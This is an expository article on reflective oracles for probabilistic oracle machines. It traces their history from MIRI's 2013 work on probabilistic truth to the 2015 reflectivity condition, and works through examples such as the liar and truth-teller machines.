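# Reflective Oracles for Probabilistic Oracle Machines: Why They Exist and What the Reflectivity Condition Does

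## Randomised machines, oracles and the problem of predicting oneself

A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers yes-or-no questions about randomised computer programs, including programs that consult the device themselves. A typical question is whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than one half. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, gave the device its standard definition in order to model agents that reason perfectly about a world containing other agents of the same kind. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, have since used it to model players who learn one another's strategies, and Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, has used it for ideal Bayesian sequence prediction. The mathematical existence of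 such a device is not obvious, because a short argument from computability theory appears to show that nothing can predict all the programs that can consult it.

### Machines, coins and oracle calls

A Turing machine is the usual mathematical model of a computer program. Rubinstein (1998), in the chapter *Computability Constraints in Games*, describes one version. Its tape extends infinitely to the right, and each cell holds one symbol from a finite set. The machine is always in one of finitely many internal states, with its head over one cell. A table of rules maps each pair of state and scanned symbol to a next state, a symbol to write and a direction to move. The machine stops when it reaches a terminal state, and on some inputs it never does.

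Because a machine's table of rules is finite, we can write the whole machine as a string of symbols and give that string to another machine as input. A universal machine can therefore take the description of a machine m and an input x, and carry out m's steps on x. It halts exactly when m halts on x, with the same output. If m runs forever on x, so does the universal machine, without ever indicating that it will not halt.

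A probabilistic oracle machine is a Turing machine that can also flip coins and query an oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues allow coins with any rational probability of heads, while Wyeth and colleagues supply an extra tape of random bits, which has the same effect. A machine's output can therefore vary between runs, and its output probability is the probability that it halts and outputs 1.

Whether a randomised machine halts can also depend on chance. Suppose a machine flips a fair coin until it gets heads, then outputs 1. The probability that it is still running after n flips is 1/2ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the machine halts with probability 1, or "almost surely", even though an endless run of tails is possible. Now suppose a machine flips the coin once, outputs 1 on heads and loops forever on tails. It outputs 1 with probability 1/2 and never halts with probability 1/2. The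 basic definition of Fallenstein and colleagues concerns machines that almost surely halt with output 0 or 1. For these machines, the probability of outputting 1 also determines the probability of outputting 0, because the two sum to 1.

The second new instruction is the oracle call. The machine writes a question on a separate tape and enters a special state, and its next step depends on whether the answer is 0 or 1. The relevant questions are whether a probabilistic oracle machine M outputs 1 with probability above p, where p is a rational number between 0 and 1. We write such a query as (M, p). M^O means M run with the oracle O.

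An oracle in this sense is just an infinite table that gives each query an answer probability x, the probability that the oracle answers 1. In a deterministic oracle, the usual kind in computability theory, every entry is 0 or 1. The table need not be computable.

The table is a complete description because, by convention, each call to the oracle is an independent draw, even when a machine repeats a query. Suppose the oracle answers 1 to some query with probability x, and a machine makes that query twice and outputs 1 exactly when both answers are 1. The machine then outputs 1 with probability x². If the oracle instead repeated its first answer, the probability would be x. A machine that requires consistent answers must therefore store them. Some of Kusum's constructions do this by storing each number obtained with the oracle's help and reusing it whenever the same request recurs.

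### Programs that contain their own description

The problem arises when a machine queries the oracle about itself. To do this, it needs its own description, and it is not clear at first that it can have one, because a program that contained a full copy of its own text would have to be longer than itself.

Stephen Kleene removed the difficulty in 1938 with what is now called the second recursion theorem. Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, recounts that the proof took up two lines of a short note. The theorem implies that, for any computation on a program's text, some program performs that computation on its own text. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, states the theorem in terms of machines. Let A be any machine that takes two inputs, a description of a machine and an ordinary input w. Then there is a machine R that, on input w, behaves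 exactly as A does when given R's own description and w.

The proof builds R with the help of a machine F that rewrites texts. Given the description of any machine M, F writes out (without running it) a new machine with two steps:

1. Run M on M's own description, and call the result r.
2. Run A on r and w.

Running F on its own description produces a machine R, whose first step is to run F on F's description. This is the same computation that produced R, so its result r is the description of R, and the second step runs A on R's description and w. R contains F rather than a copy of itself, and uses F to reconstruct its own description at the start of its run.

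F only handles text, and a coin flip or an oracle call is just another instruction in that text, so the construction works equally well for probabilistic oracle machines. Fenner credits Raymond Smullyan with a version for pairs. For any two tasks, there are two machines that carry them out, each with access to the complete code of both.

### Simulation that never ends

An obvious way to predict a program whose full code is known is to run it. Suppose program A begins by simulating B, and B begins by simulating A. The simulated B then starts a simulation of A, which starts another simulation of B, and so on. No simulation ever returns a result, so both programs run forever. The same method would have worked for either program against an opponent that did not simulate it back.

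The same problem can arise with a single machine. Fenner sets as an exercise a machine that runs itself on the empty input, then rejects if the simulated copy accepts and accepts if the copy rejects. This machine is valid, although its description looks contradictory. If it ever accepted or rejected, its copy would have done the same, and the machine would have had to give the opposite answer. It therefore never answers, and the simulation runs forever.

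Even a cleverer analysis of the code, used instead of simulation, cannot always give the correct answer in finite time. Rubinstein considers this alternative and describes a machine m′ that no such analysis can predict. Given a predictor m, m′ recovers its own description, computes what m outputs when m receives m′ as input, and outputs something else. Whatever method m uses, it either predicts m′ wrongly or never finishes.

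### A program that does the opposite

An oracle call always returns an answer, so an oracle cannot avoid answering by looping forever, which makes self-prediction harder. Suppose a deterministic oracle D were right about every machine that uses it. Then, for each query (M, p) in which M, run with D, halts almost surely with output 0 or 1, D would answer 1 if the probability that M outputs 1 is above p and 0 if it is below p. If the two are equal, either answer will do.

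By the recursion theorem, there is a machine L that computes its own description, queries the oracle on (L, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the answer. This is the liar machine, which Fallenstein and colleagues write as M^O() = 1 − O(M, 0.5). It makes one call and halts whichever of the two possible answers it receives, so D must answer the query correctly.

- If D answers 1, L outputs 0 for certain. Its output probability is 0, which is below 1/2, so the right answer was 0.
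- If D answers 0, L outputs 1 for certain. Its output probability is 1, which is above 1/2, so the right answer was 1.

D is wrong in both cases, so no such oracle exists. Any other threshold strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same result as 1/2. Excluding L as a single exception would not help, because adding idle instructions to its code produces infinitely many other machines, each of which queries D about itself and makes D wrong in the same way.

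This is a diagonal argument, like the one that shows the halting problem to be undecidable. In Fenner's version of that proof, the predictor is a Turing machine, which the contrary machine runs on its own description, and it follows that no program can do the predictor's job. Here L calls D without running it. The proof makes no assumption about how D arrives at its answers, so it rules out uncomputable tables as well as computable ones. Its only substantive assumption is that the entry for (L, 1/2) is 0 or 1. Allowing machines to flip coins does not avoid the contradiction, since L flips none. Fallenstein and colleagues avoid it by letting the oracle's own answers be random.

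### Why a halting oracle does not help

A halting oracle, which correctly reports whether any ordinary Turing machine halts on a given input, lets a program predict any such machine. The program queries the oracle and runs the machine only if it halts. The same oracle also works for ordinary machines that flip coins. A program can compute increasing lower bounds on the probability of a given output by following more and more of the machine's possible runs. The probability exceeds p exactly when a search for a lower bound above p halts, which the oracle can determine.

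The halting oracle covers only machines without an oracle, so its table has no entry for a program that consults the oracle. As Fallenstein and colleagues point out, two players who both consult the halting oracle therefore cannot use it to predict each other.

A stronger oracle, the Turing jump of the first, answers halting questions about machines that use the first oracle. It cannot in general answer them about machines that use the jump itself, which requires another jump. Kusum describes the same regress in the theory of prediction, where the goal is an optimal predictor for a class of hypotheses. For the natural class attached to a deterministic oracle, the optimal predictor's forecasts are not computable with that oracle. The jump makes them computable, but it also brings a larger class of hypotheses, whose optimal predictor is not computable with the jump. A program with a stronger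 oracle in this sequence can predict one with a weaker oracle, but this does not help two players who are supposed to predict each other as equals.

### Players as Turing machines

Game theorists ran into the problem well before reflective oracles were proposed. In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), the economist Ken Binmore considered players who are Turing machines and who exchange their Gödel numbers, which encode their programs, before play begins. He reasoned, in a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, that a perfectly rational machine ought to be able to predict opponents whose design it knows in every detail. A universal machine can do this if it only watches the game, but if it also plays, it cannot predict every opposing move without error. In this sense, he held, perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal. In the second part of the essay (1988), he explored what modelling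 rational players as computing machines involves.

The severity of this problem depends on the game. Rubinstein gives each player a default action, which applies whenever that player's machine fails to halt or outputs nonsense, and looks for a machine that makes the best reply to every possible opponent. Such a machine exists in a game where both players mainly want to match and have the same default. It computes what the opponent's machine does against it and copies that action. Two copies of this machine simulate each other forever, so the default applies to both and they match. In another of his games, the first player's best reply to a is a, and the best reply to b is a third action, c. An opponent can compute the first player's choice and then pick whichever action makes that choice a bad one, so no machine makes the best reply to every opponent.

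Rubinstein doubts that any of this matters much for the study of bounded rationality, because he thinks the interesting difficulties come from limits on time, memory and observation. That seems right for real people. Fallenstein and colleagues, however, study the idealisation itself. They grant that real agents have finite resources, but they keep the perfect reasoner as a first approximation, as economics and statistics already do. They argue that this reasoner is incoherent, even with unlimited computing power, once the world it reasons about contains others like it.

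We cannot repair the oracle by correcting its table one entry at a time, because changing an entry changes the behaviour of every machine that makes that query, which may in turn change the correct entries for those machines. Consistency alone is easy to achieve. An oracle that always answers 0 leads to no contradiction, and every machine that calls it has a definite output probability, but its answers carry no information. A useful oracle has to be right about all the machines that call it at once, wherever their output probabilities lie clearly above or below the threshold. Can any table of answer probabilities meet this requirement and still be consistent?

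## Earlier versions, from probabilistic truth to oracles, 2013 to March 2015

The same contradiction arises in logic when a language describes which of its own sentences are true, and the idea of using probabilities to avoid it first appeared in that field. In March 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász released a draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, which grew out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in a theorem Alfred Tarski published in 1936.

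### A probability in place of truth

Tarski's theorem applies to languages expressive enough to formulate statements about their own sentences, using a code number 'φ' for each sentence φ. No such language contains a predicate True for which True('φ') holds exactly when φ does. If one did, it would also contain a liar sentence G, equivalent to the negation of True('G'), and G would be true exactly when it was not.

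The draft mentions two standard responses. One is to define truth for the language in a stronger metalanguage, which needs a metalanguage of its own, much as each Turing jump needs another. The other is to leave sentences such as G neither true nor false. The draft describes this second response as unsatisfying, because the language has no way to test which sentences are undefined, and many harmless self-referential sentences become undefined along with the liar.

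They instead gave every sentence a probability. *Walkthrough of definability of truth*, a blog commentary on the draft, explains that these probabilities must be coherent. A model is a mathematical structure in which each sentence of the language is either true or false. A function P that assigns probabilities to sentences is coherent if there is a probability distribution over models such that, for every sentence φ, P(φ) is the total probability of the models where φ is true. The authors then added a symbol for P to the language, so that a sentence could mention P('φ'), and looked for a coherent P that assigns accurate probabilities to sentences about its own values.

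The obvious requirement, that for all rational numbers a and b, a < P(φ) < b holds exactly when P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1, is too strong. It leads to a contradiction for a sentence G equivalent to P('G') < 1. If P(G) < 1, the requirement gives the statement P('G') < 1 probability 1, and since that statement is equivalent to G, P(G) = 1. If P(G) = 1, the equivalent statement P('G') < 1 also has probability 1, so the requirement implies that P(G) < 1.

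The draft keeps only one direction, the reflection principle:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

The function may now be uncertain about its own values, but only by an infinitesimal amount. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) illustrates this with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The principle would give the sentence probability 1 if its probability were below 0.3, and probability 0 if it were above 0.3, so its probability must be exactly 0.3. This is consistent because the function assigns probability 0.3 to its own value being infinitesimally below 0.3, and 0.7 to its not being below. It still assigns probability 1 to the value lying between 0.2999 and 0.30001.

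The proof that such a function exists starts with all coherent functions that give probability 1 to a fixed base theory. It maps each function P to the set of these functions that give probability 1 to every true statement of the form a < P('φ') < b. This set is never empty, since we can take a model of the base theory, interpret the new symbol in it as P itself, and put all the probability on that model. The set is convex, because if two functions give a statement probability 1, so does any mixture of them. A limit of permitted choices is also permitted for the limiting function, because if a < P(φ) < b, the same strict inequalities hold for every function close enough to P. These properties allow us to apply Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which covers maps from points to sets, to obtain a function that lies in its own set and therefore satisfies the reflection principle.

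Christiano came up with the idea. According to Yudkowsky, the group spent a week proving that one version after another could not work, and then, a day after the workshop should have ended, found one that seemed to work. A reader soon noticed that the printed theorem covered only sentences without the new symbol, which made it trivial. This was a misprint, since the proof covered the full language.

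The proof gives no way to compute the function. A later forum post, *A limit computable self reflective distribution*, concerns a version that computable approximations approach in the limit. A function that satisfies the reflection principle also cannot assign probability 1 to the general statement that it does so, since this would lead to a contradiction, and this limitation is harder to remove. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* strengthens this by ruling out any positive probability for coherence together with a reflection principle stated inside the language. The stronger result came from an attempt to build a logic that could reason about reflective oracles.

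### From sentences to machines

*Topological truth predicates*, which Benja Fallenstein posted on 15 November 2014 as Benya_Fallenstein (2014), adapted the idea to decisions. An agent that chooses between actions a and a′ needs to know which has the higher expected utility, the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Fallenstein therefore used a function θ of two sentences, φ and ψ, that cannot both be true. θ is 0 if φ is true, 1 if ψ is true, and can be any number from 0 to 1 if neither is true. An oracle returns "true" with probability θ. For the agent, φ is the statement that a is strictly better and ψ is the statement that a′ is strictly better, and the agent takes a′ when the oracle returns "true". If the actions are equally good, the oracle's answer can be random because either choice is optimal.

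The sentences φ and ψ may mention θ, so they must meet a topological condition: if either is true for one choice of θ, it must also be true for every choice close enough to it. A strict inequality between expected utilities can meet this condition, but a claim that some value of θ is exactly 1/2 does not. Fallenstein drew the approach from both game theory and Christiano's reflection principle. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, no pair of definite choices is stable, but a pair of fair coin flips is. The proof that a suitable θ exists again used Kakutani's theorem, but it also assumed that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which goes beyond the axioms of standard set theory.

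Christiano commented that few people would be able to understand the idea in this form, and described a version for machines. He and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had discussed that version in March 2013, and he and Jessica Taylor had worked it out that April. The machine version is about as old as the result on truth, though it did not appear on the forum until late 2014.

Christiano's oracle takes a machine M and a whole number n and returns a rational number, possibly at random. The number must lie within 1/n of the interval from the probability that M outputs 1 to one minus the probability that M outputs 0. When M almost surely halts with output 0 or 1, this interval is a single point, and the oracle estimates the probability that M outputs 1. A liar machine can query the oracle about itself with n = 10, then output 1 if the estimate is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The oracle can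 return 0.45 half the time and 0.55 the other half. The machine then outputs 1 with probability 1/2, and both estimates are within the allowed error of 1/10.

Fallenstein replied with a new post, "Oracle machines instead of topological truth predicates", which simplified the question. The oracle now answered a query (M, p) with "true" if M's output probability was above p, "false" if it was below, and one of the two at random if they were equal. These rules applied only to machines that halt almost surely with output 0 or 1 *whatever* oracle they use. For any other machine, the oracle returned "false".

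That last rule, which Fallenstein called "a devious trick", gives the oracle extra power. It lets the oracle determine whether an ordinary randomised machine T halts almost surely. The query uses threshold 0 and a new machine that runs T and outputs 1 when T halts. The answer is "true" if T halts almost surely and "false" otherwise, because the new machine is then ineligible. A further argument in the comments showed that recognising the eligible machines takes exactly the power of a double halting oracle, the Turing jump of the ordinary one.

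### An oracle without a threshold

In the discussion of this post, Christiano asked whether the restriction to machines that always halt was necessary, and outlined a simpler oracle. It takes only a machine as input, and returns 1 with the probability that the machine outputs 1. Calling it is like running the machine once, except that the call always returns an answer.

To define it, treat a machine partway through its run as a machine in its own right, so that the oracle's table has an entry for every possible state of every machine. Write s(A) for the probability that the oracle returns 1 when asked about state A. Given any table s, compute a new one by looking one step ahead:

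- If A has halted, its new entry is 1 if the output is 1, and 0 otherwise.
- If A makes an ordinary step to B, its new entry is s(B).
- If A flips a coin that leads to B with probability r and to C otherwise, its new entry is r·s(B) + (1 − r)·s(C).
- If A asks the oracle about X, and moves to B on answer 1 and to C on answer 0, its new entry is s(X)·s(B) + (1 − s(X))·s(C).

Each new entry is computed from at most three old ones using only addition and multiplication, so the update is continuous. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. The theorem applies directly to finite tables, and a standard extension covers tables with infinitely many entries between 0 and 1. The update therefore leaves at least one table unchanged.

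Such a table has the right entries. Applying the update T times shows that s(A) equals the probability that A outputs 1 within T steps, plus a contribution from runs that are still going. If A halts almost surely, that contribution shrinks to zero as T grows, so s(A) is the probability that A outputs 1. Machines that may run forever are also allowed, and their unfinished runs can be counted toward either answer. For example, a machine that only loops gives the condition s(A) = s(A), which any value satisfies.

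For the liar machine L, which asks about itself and outputs the opposite, the update gives 1 − s(L). The only solution of s(L) = 1 − s(L) is 1/2, so the oracle returns each answer half the time, and L outputs each bit half the time. If a machine instead asks about itself twice and outputs 1 unless both answers are 1, its entry must satisfy s = 1 − s², because the calls are independent. The positive solution is about 0.618, so the table contains an irrational number even though the machine's code doesn't.

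### Why samples do not pick the better action

An agent cannot estimate an action's value by repeatedly simulating its environment because, as Fallenstein and colleagues note, the environment may contain other agents of the same type. The sampling oracle removes this difficulty, but its answers are still samples.

Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability q, where q is above 1/2 if action 1 is better and below 1/2 if action 0 is better. The agent could call the oracle 101 times and take the majority answer. If q is 0.51, the agent picks the better action about 58 percent of the time. With 10,001 calls, that rises to about 98 percent, but if q is 0.501, it is again about 58 percent.

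A better stopping rule would not make the choice exact. Any finite series of answers that can occur when q is 0.49 can also occur, with a different probability, when q is 0.51. So if a series leads the agent to choose action 0 when q is 0.49, the agent will sometimes make the same choice when q is 0.51, where it is a mistake. The agent's probability of choosing action 1 varies smoothly with q, but the best choice jumps from action 0 to action 1 as q passes 1/2.

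A threshold puts this jump into the oracle, which answers 1 with certainty as soon as q exceeds 1/2, so the update is no longer continuous. Suppose a machine N makes the query (X, p) and outputs the answer. N's output probability is then the oracle's answer probability x for that query. The oracle's entry for (N, 1/2) has to be 1 whenever x is above 1/2 and 0 whenever x is below it, which no continuous rule can achieve. Fallenstein solved this by permitting every value from 0 to 1 at the jump, which makes the update a set-valued map and requires Kakutani's theorem instead of Brouwer's.

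A threshold oracle can also produce samples, so adding thresholds doesn't remove that ability. To sample from a machine that outputs 1 with probability q, a procedure flips a fair coin until it first lands heads, on flip k. It then finds and outputs the kth binary digit of q by repeated halving, asking the oracle whether q is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer, and so on. The first heads comes on flip k with probability 1/2ᵏ, and the kth digit contributes 1/2ᵏ to q if it is 1, so the procedure outputs 1 with probability q. Fallenstein used this expansion in the reply to Christiano.

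The sampling oracle is enough for an agent that only needs to be nearly optimal, and Christiano suggested that this simpler notion might be useful elsewhere. Fallenstein wanted exactly optimal agents, like the ideal reasoner of decision theory, which need the threshold.

The same discussion showed why separate calls to the oracle must be independent. Suppose two players of Matching Pennies receive the same answer whenever they make the same query. One player uses the oracle to find the better action. The other, who wins when the coins differ, makes the same query, learns what the first player will do, and does the opposite. The second player wins every time, so the first player's choice was not optimal.

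### Longer outputs and a return to single bits

Fallenstein next used the oracle for Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every program that might be producing a sequence and gives shorter programs more weight. A program drawn at random may stop producing output, and the rule about machines that always halt made such programs awkward to include. *Multibit reflective oracles* (Benya_Fallenstein, 2015), posted on 25 January, changed the query to specify a machine, a string of bits and a threshold. The query now concerned the probability that the machine's output begins with that string. The oracle now filled in missing probabilities arbitrarily but consistently when a machine produced too few bits.

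Filtering out the faulty programs would not work, because if the oracle could report which machines eventually loop, a machine could query the oracle about itself and loop exactly when the oracle reported that it would not. Filling in the probabilities avoids this contradiction. It also made the predictor simple to define. The predictor draws a program at random, runs it, and queries the oracle about the result.

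On 22 March 2015, Jessica Taylor listed these versions in order in *Forum Digest* (jessicata, 2015). The last of Fallenstein's posts on the list, "Single-bit reflective oracles are enough", dropped the longer queries, since a program can ask for the probability of each bit given the bits before it. In the version that Fallenstein and colleagues published that August, each query is therefore about a single bit and still includes the threshold, but a machine only has to halt almost surely with the oracle in question, not with every possible oracle.

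## The reflectivity condition of 2015 and what it forces

The definition that Fallenstein and colleagues published settles which questions a reflective oracle has to answer correctly, and what a correct answer is. A pair (M, p) counts as a query for an oracle O if p is a rational number from 0 to 1 and M^O almost surely halts with output 0 or 1. Write q for the output probability of M^O. The reflectivity condition has two clauses:

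- If q > p, the oracle answers 1 with probability 1.
- If q < p, the oracle answers 0 with probability 1.

Neither clause applies when q = p, so the answer probability x can then be any number from 0 to 1. An oracle is reflective if it satisfies both clauses for every query.

Neither clause is useful alone, because an oracle could satisfy it by always giving the same answer. Together, they force the answer to change from 1 to 0 as the threshold rises past q.

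An answer of 1 therefore shows that q is at least p, and an answer of 0 shows that q is at most p. If q = p, both statements are true, so the oracle can answer at random without being wrong in this sense. A machine that always outputs 0 has q = 0, so the oracle may answer 1 when the threshold p is also 0. An answer of 1 at threshold 0 therefore does not prove that the machine ever outputs 1.

Later papers state the condition in other forms. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) let the machine take an input and require the oracle to answer 0 when the machine outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. Wyeth and colleagues and Kusum require each machine to have a cutoff, a number at which the oracle's answers switch from 1 to 0 as the threshold p rises. If a machine almost surely halts with output 0 or 1, and outputs 1 with probability q, then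 it outputs 0 with probability 1 − q and its only possible cutoff is q, so all these versions agree with the original. They add requirements only for machines that may run forever.

### A coin that lands heads 30 percent of the time

Let C be a machine that flips a coin with probability 0.3 of heads and outputs 1 on heads. It never calls the oracle, so q is 0.3 whatever the oracle does. At threshold 0.2 a reflective oracle always answers 1, and at 0.4 it always answers 0. At 0.3 it may always answer 0, always answer 1, or answer 1 on, say, 62 percent of calls.

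The choice of x can affect what the oracle must answer about other machines. If a machine N queries the oracle on (C, 0.3) and outputs the answer, the oracle must always answer 1 to (N, 1/2) when x is 0.62, and always answer 0 when x is 0.1.

The choice can even affect which pairs count as queries. Suppose a machine queries the oracle on (C, 0.3), outputs 0 if the answer is 0, and loops forever if the answer is 1. If x is 0, this machine almost surely halts, so the oracle must answer questions about it correctly. If x is greater than 0, the machine may run forever, and the 2015 definition places no requirement on answers about it. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore define a query relative to a particular oracle.

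The condition also has a restricted version. An oracle is reflective on a set of queries R if it satisfies the two clauses for every query in R. The oracle that always answers 0 is reflective on the set containing only (C, 0.4), but not on the set containing only (C, 0.2). Restricting the condition lets us study a few entries of the infinite table at a time. By the existence theorem, we can make any oracle reflective on R without changing its answer probabilities outside R.

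Answers outside R may be wrong, and answers inside R must then correctly describe how machines behave when they receive those wrong answers. Suppose a machine queries (C, 0.2) and outputs the answer. With a reflective oracle, it always outputs 1. If (C, 0.2) lies outside R, the oracle may always answer 0, in which case the machine always outputs 0. If R includes the query about whether this machine outputs 1 with probability above or below 1/2, an oracle that is reflective on R must then report that the probability is below 1/2.

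### Measuring an output probability by binary search

The oracle's answers are certain except at a tie, so a machine can use them to locate an output probability by repeated halving, the same method that lets a threshold oracle produce samples. The machine keeps the upper half of the interval after a 1 and the lower half after a 0. The first five queries for the machine C are as follows.

| Threshold | Answer | Interval that contains q |
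|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3/8 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 5/16 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 9/32 | 1 | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |

After n queries the interval has width 1/2ⁿ, so ten queries make it narrower than 0.001. Estimating the probability by running C and counting the ones would take about 210,000 runs to bring the standard error down to 0.001, and the estimate could still be off by more than that.

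The search still works if a query is a tie. For a fair coin, q is 1/2 and the first query is a tie. If the oracle answers 1, the search keeps the upper half, and every later answer is 0, so the upper end of the interval falls towards 1/2. If the oracle answers 0, every later answer is 1 and the lower end rises towards 1/2. Two searches may end with different intervals, but both contain 1/2. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes the same point about a related oracle, which obeys the same two clauses but answers questions about only one predictor. A bounded number of queries is enough for any desired precision, despite the random answers at ties.

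Wyeth and colleagues call these output probabilities estimable with access to the oracle, meaning that a machine can compute them to any requested precision. They point out that the search never runs the machine it measures and uses the machine's description only to write the queries. Two machines can therefore estimate each other's output probabilities to within 0.001, each finishing after ten oracle calls, whereas two machines that simulate each other could run forever.

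The search cannot always establish that q exactly equals a threshold p. If a machine makes the same query twice and receives a 1 and a 0, then q is both at least p and at most p, so q = p. But the oracle may also give the same answer every time at a tie. If it always answers 1, no number of calls can distinguish a tie from a value of q very slightly above p.

Inspecting the code helps in easy cases such as C, but no method works for every machine. Suppose a machine E always halted and correctly decided whether a given machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. By the recursion theorem, there is a machine M that runs E on M's own description, outputs 1 if E returns yes, and otherwise outputs the result of a fair coin flip. M then outputs 1 with probability 1 if E returns yes and with probability exactly 1/2 if E returns no, so E is wrong in both cases.

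### When an answer changes its own subject

For a machine like C, which does not call the oracle, the condition uses the machine's output probability to determine the oracle's answers. When a machine calls the oracle, the answers also help determine its output probability. A reflective oracle's answer probabilities must remain correct after this feedback.

If there is a limit on how many calls a machine can make, we can write its output probability as a polynomial in the answer probabilities, as Fallenstein and colleagues do. List every sequence of answers the machine could receive, work out the probability of each, and add up the cases in which it outputs 1. For a machine whose only query is about itself, at threshold p, this gives a polynomial f(x) in a single unknown, the answer probability x for that query. The reflectivity condition for this query then permits exactly these values of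 x:

- x = 1, if f(1) is at least p;
- x = 0, if f(0) is at most p;
- any x for which f(x) = p.

At least one value is always permitted. If neither 0 nor 1 is permitted, then f(0) is above p and f(1) is below p. f is a polynomial and therefore continuous, so f(x) equals p for some x between 0 and 1, and that x is permitted. A machine whose only query is about itself therefore never produces a contradiction, however it uses the answer. The full table is harder because its entries affect one another, and the existence proof needs a fixed-point theorem.

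### The liar machine

The liar machine L queries the oracle on (L, p), where p lies strictly between 0 and 1, and outputs the opposite of the answer, so f(x) = 1 − x.

The contradiction that ruled out deterministic oracles excludes x = 0 and x = 1, so the oracle must randomise. It may do so only if L's output probability, 1 − x, equals p, which gives x = 1 − p.

At threshold 0.2, for example, the oracle must answer 1 on 80 percent of calls, and L outputs 1 on the other 20 percent. At threshold 0.9, the oracle must answer 1 on 10 percent of calls, and L outputs 1 on the other 90 percent. At threshold 1/2, both probabilities are 1/2. Fallenstein and colleagues use this case to show that the liar causes no contradiction. Leike and colleagues note that every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin flip, even though the definition only permits randomness at a tie.

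The oracle can answer the liar L without randomness when the threshold p is 0 or 1. If p = 0 and the oracle always answers 1, L always outputs 0, so its probability of outputting 1 is 0, which ties with the threshold. If p = 1 and the oracle always answers 0, L always outputs 1, and the probability again ties with the threshold.

An observer loses very little information about L because of the random answers. When p = 0.2, the oracle always answers 1 to the query (L, 0.19) and always answers 0 to (L, 0.21), so a binary search finds L's output probability as easily as it finds C's. But nobody can learn from the oracle what L will output on a particular run, because L's output depends on the answer it receives, and an observer who makes the same query gets a fresh, independent draw.

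Splitting the liar between two machines does not rule out a reflective oracle either. Suppose A queries (B, 1/2) and outputs the answer, while B queries (A, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 to (B, 1/2) with probability above 1/2, then A outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. The oracle must then always answer 1 to (A, 1/2), so B always outputs 0, and the oracle should always have answered 0 to (B, 1/2), which is a contradiction. The same reasoning with the answers reversed rules out a probability below 1/2, so the probability must be exactly 1/2. Since the oracle randomises about B, B must also output 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle must answer 1 to (A, 1/2) half the time. The condition therefore forces both answers to be random, even though neither machine queries the oracle about itself.

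### The truth-teller machine

The truth-teller machine K queries the oracle on (K, p) and outputs the answer, so f(x) = x. If p is again strictly between 0 and 1, the condition permits three answer probabilities.

- If x = 1, K always outputs 1. Its output probability is above p, so the answer 1 is correct.
- If x = 0, K always outputs 0. Its output probability is below p, so the answer 0 is correct.
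- If x = p, K outputs 1 with probability p. This is a tie, so the oracle may randomise.

No other value works. For instance, if p = 0.3 and the oracle answered 1 with probability 0.4, K would output 1 with probability 0.4. That is above the threshold, so the oracle would have to answer 1 every time.

The liar's output probability moves away from whatever answer it receives, so only one value is consistent. For the truth-teller, receiving either definite answer makes that answer correct. Nothing in K's code favours any of the three values, and the reflectivity condition allows all of them. This is the simplest case in which different reflective oracles can give the same machine different behaviour.

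The oracles disagree on more than one entry. If x = 1, the oracle must answer 1 about K at every threshold below 1. If x = 0, it must answer 0 about K at every threshold above 0. If x = p, the answers change from 1 to 0 at p. Each oracle is accurate about K when K runs with that oracle, and a binary search finds an output probability of 1, 0 or p respectively.

At the extreme thresholds, p = 0 and p = 1, x can only be 0 or 1. When p = 0, for example, x = 0 is allowed because the output probability then equals p, while any positive x makes the output probability exceed p, which forces x to be 1.

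### A liar that takes three answers

The liar depends on noise in the oracle's answers, so one might try to defeat the oracle by having the liar repeat the same query several times and output the opposite of the majority answer. If each answer is 1 with probability 0.6, the majority of three is 1 with probability 0.648. With enough repetitions, the majority almost certainly matches even a slight bias in the answers.

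Take the case of three calls and threshold 1/2. The probability that at least two of the answers are 1 is 3x² − 2x³, since all three are 1 with probability x³ and exactly two are 1 with probability 3x²(1 − x). The machine outputs the opposite of the majority, so

f(x) = 1 − 3x² + 2x³.

The polynomial equals 1 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 1, so neither definite answer is correct, just as with the ordinary liar. It falls steadily between these points and equals 1/2 only at x = 1/2, so the oracle must answer each call with a fair coin flip. All three answers are then 1 with probability 1/8, and exactly two are 1 with probability 3/8, so the majority is 1 with probability 1/2. Taking a majority doesn't change the probability here because it only amplifies an existing bias, and a fair coin has none.

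At other thresholds, repetition does change the answer probability x. At threshold 0.3, the ordinary liar requires x = 0.7, the liar that takes three answers requires x to be about 0.637, and one that takes 101 answers requires about 0.526. In every case the machine's output probability is exactly 0.3. More repetitions make f steeper, so the permitted x moves closer to 1/2, but f remains continuous and still crosses the threshold. Only infinitely many repetitions could make f discontinuous, and a machine that waited for infinitely many answers would never halt.

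### Fixed rules for ties

The definition needs the freedom it allows at ties. Suppose it instead fixed the answer at a tie, for instance by requiring the oracle to answer 1 whenever q is at least p. Every answer would then be definite, so the liar's probability of outputting 1 would be either 0 or 1. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, there would be no tie and the new rule would never apply, so the contradiction that ruled out every deterministic oracle would return. A rule that fixes the answer at 0 fails in the same way.

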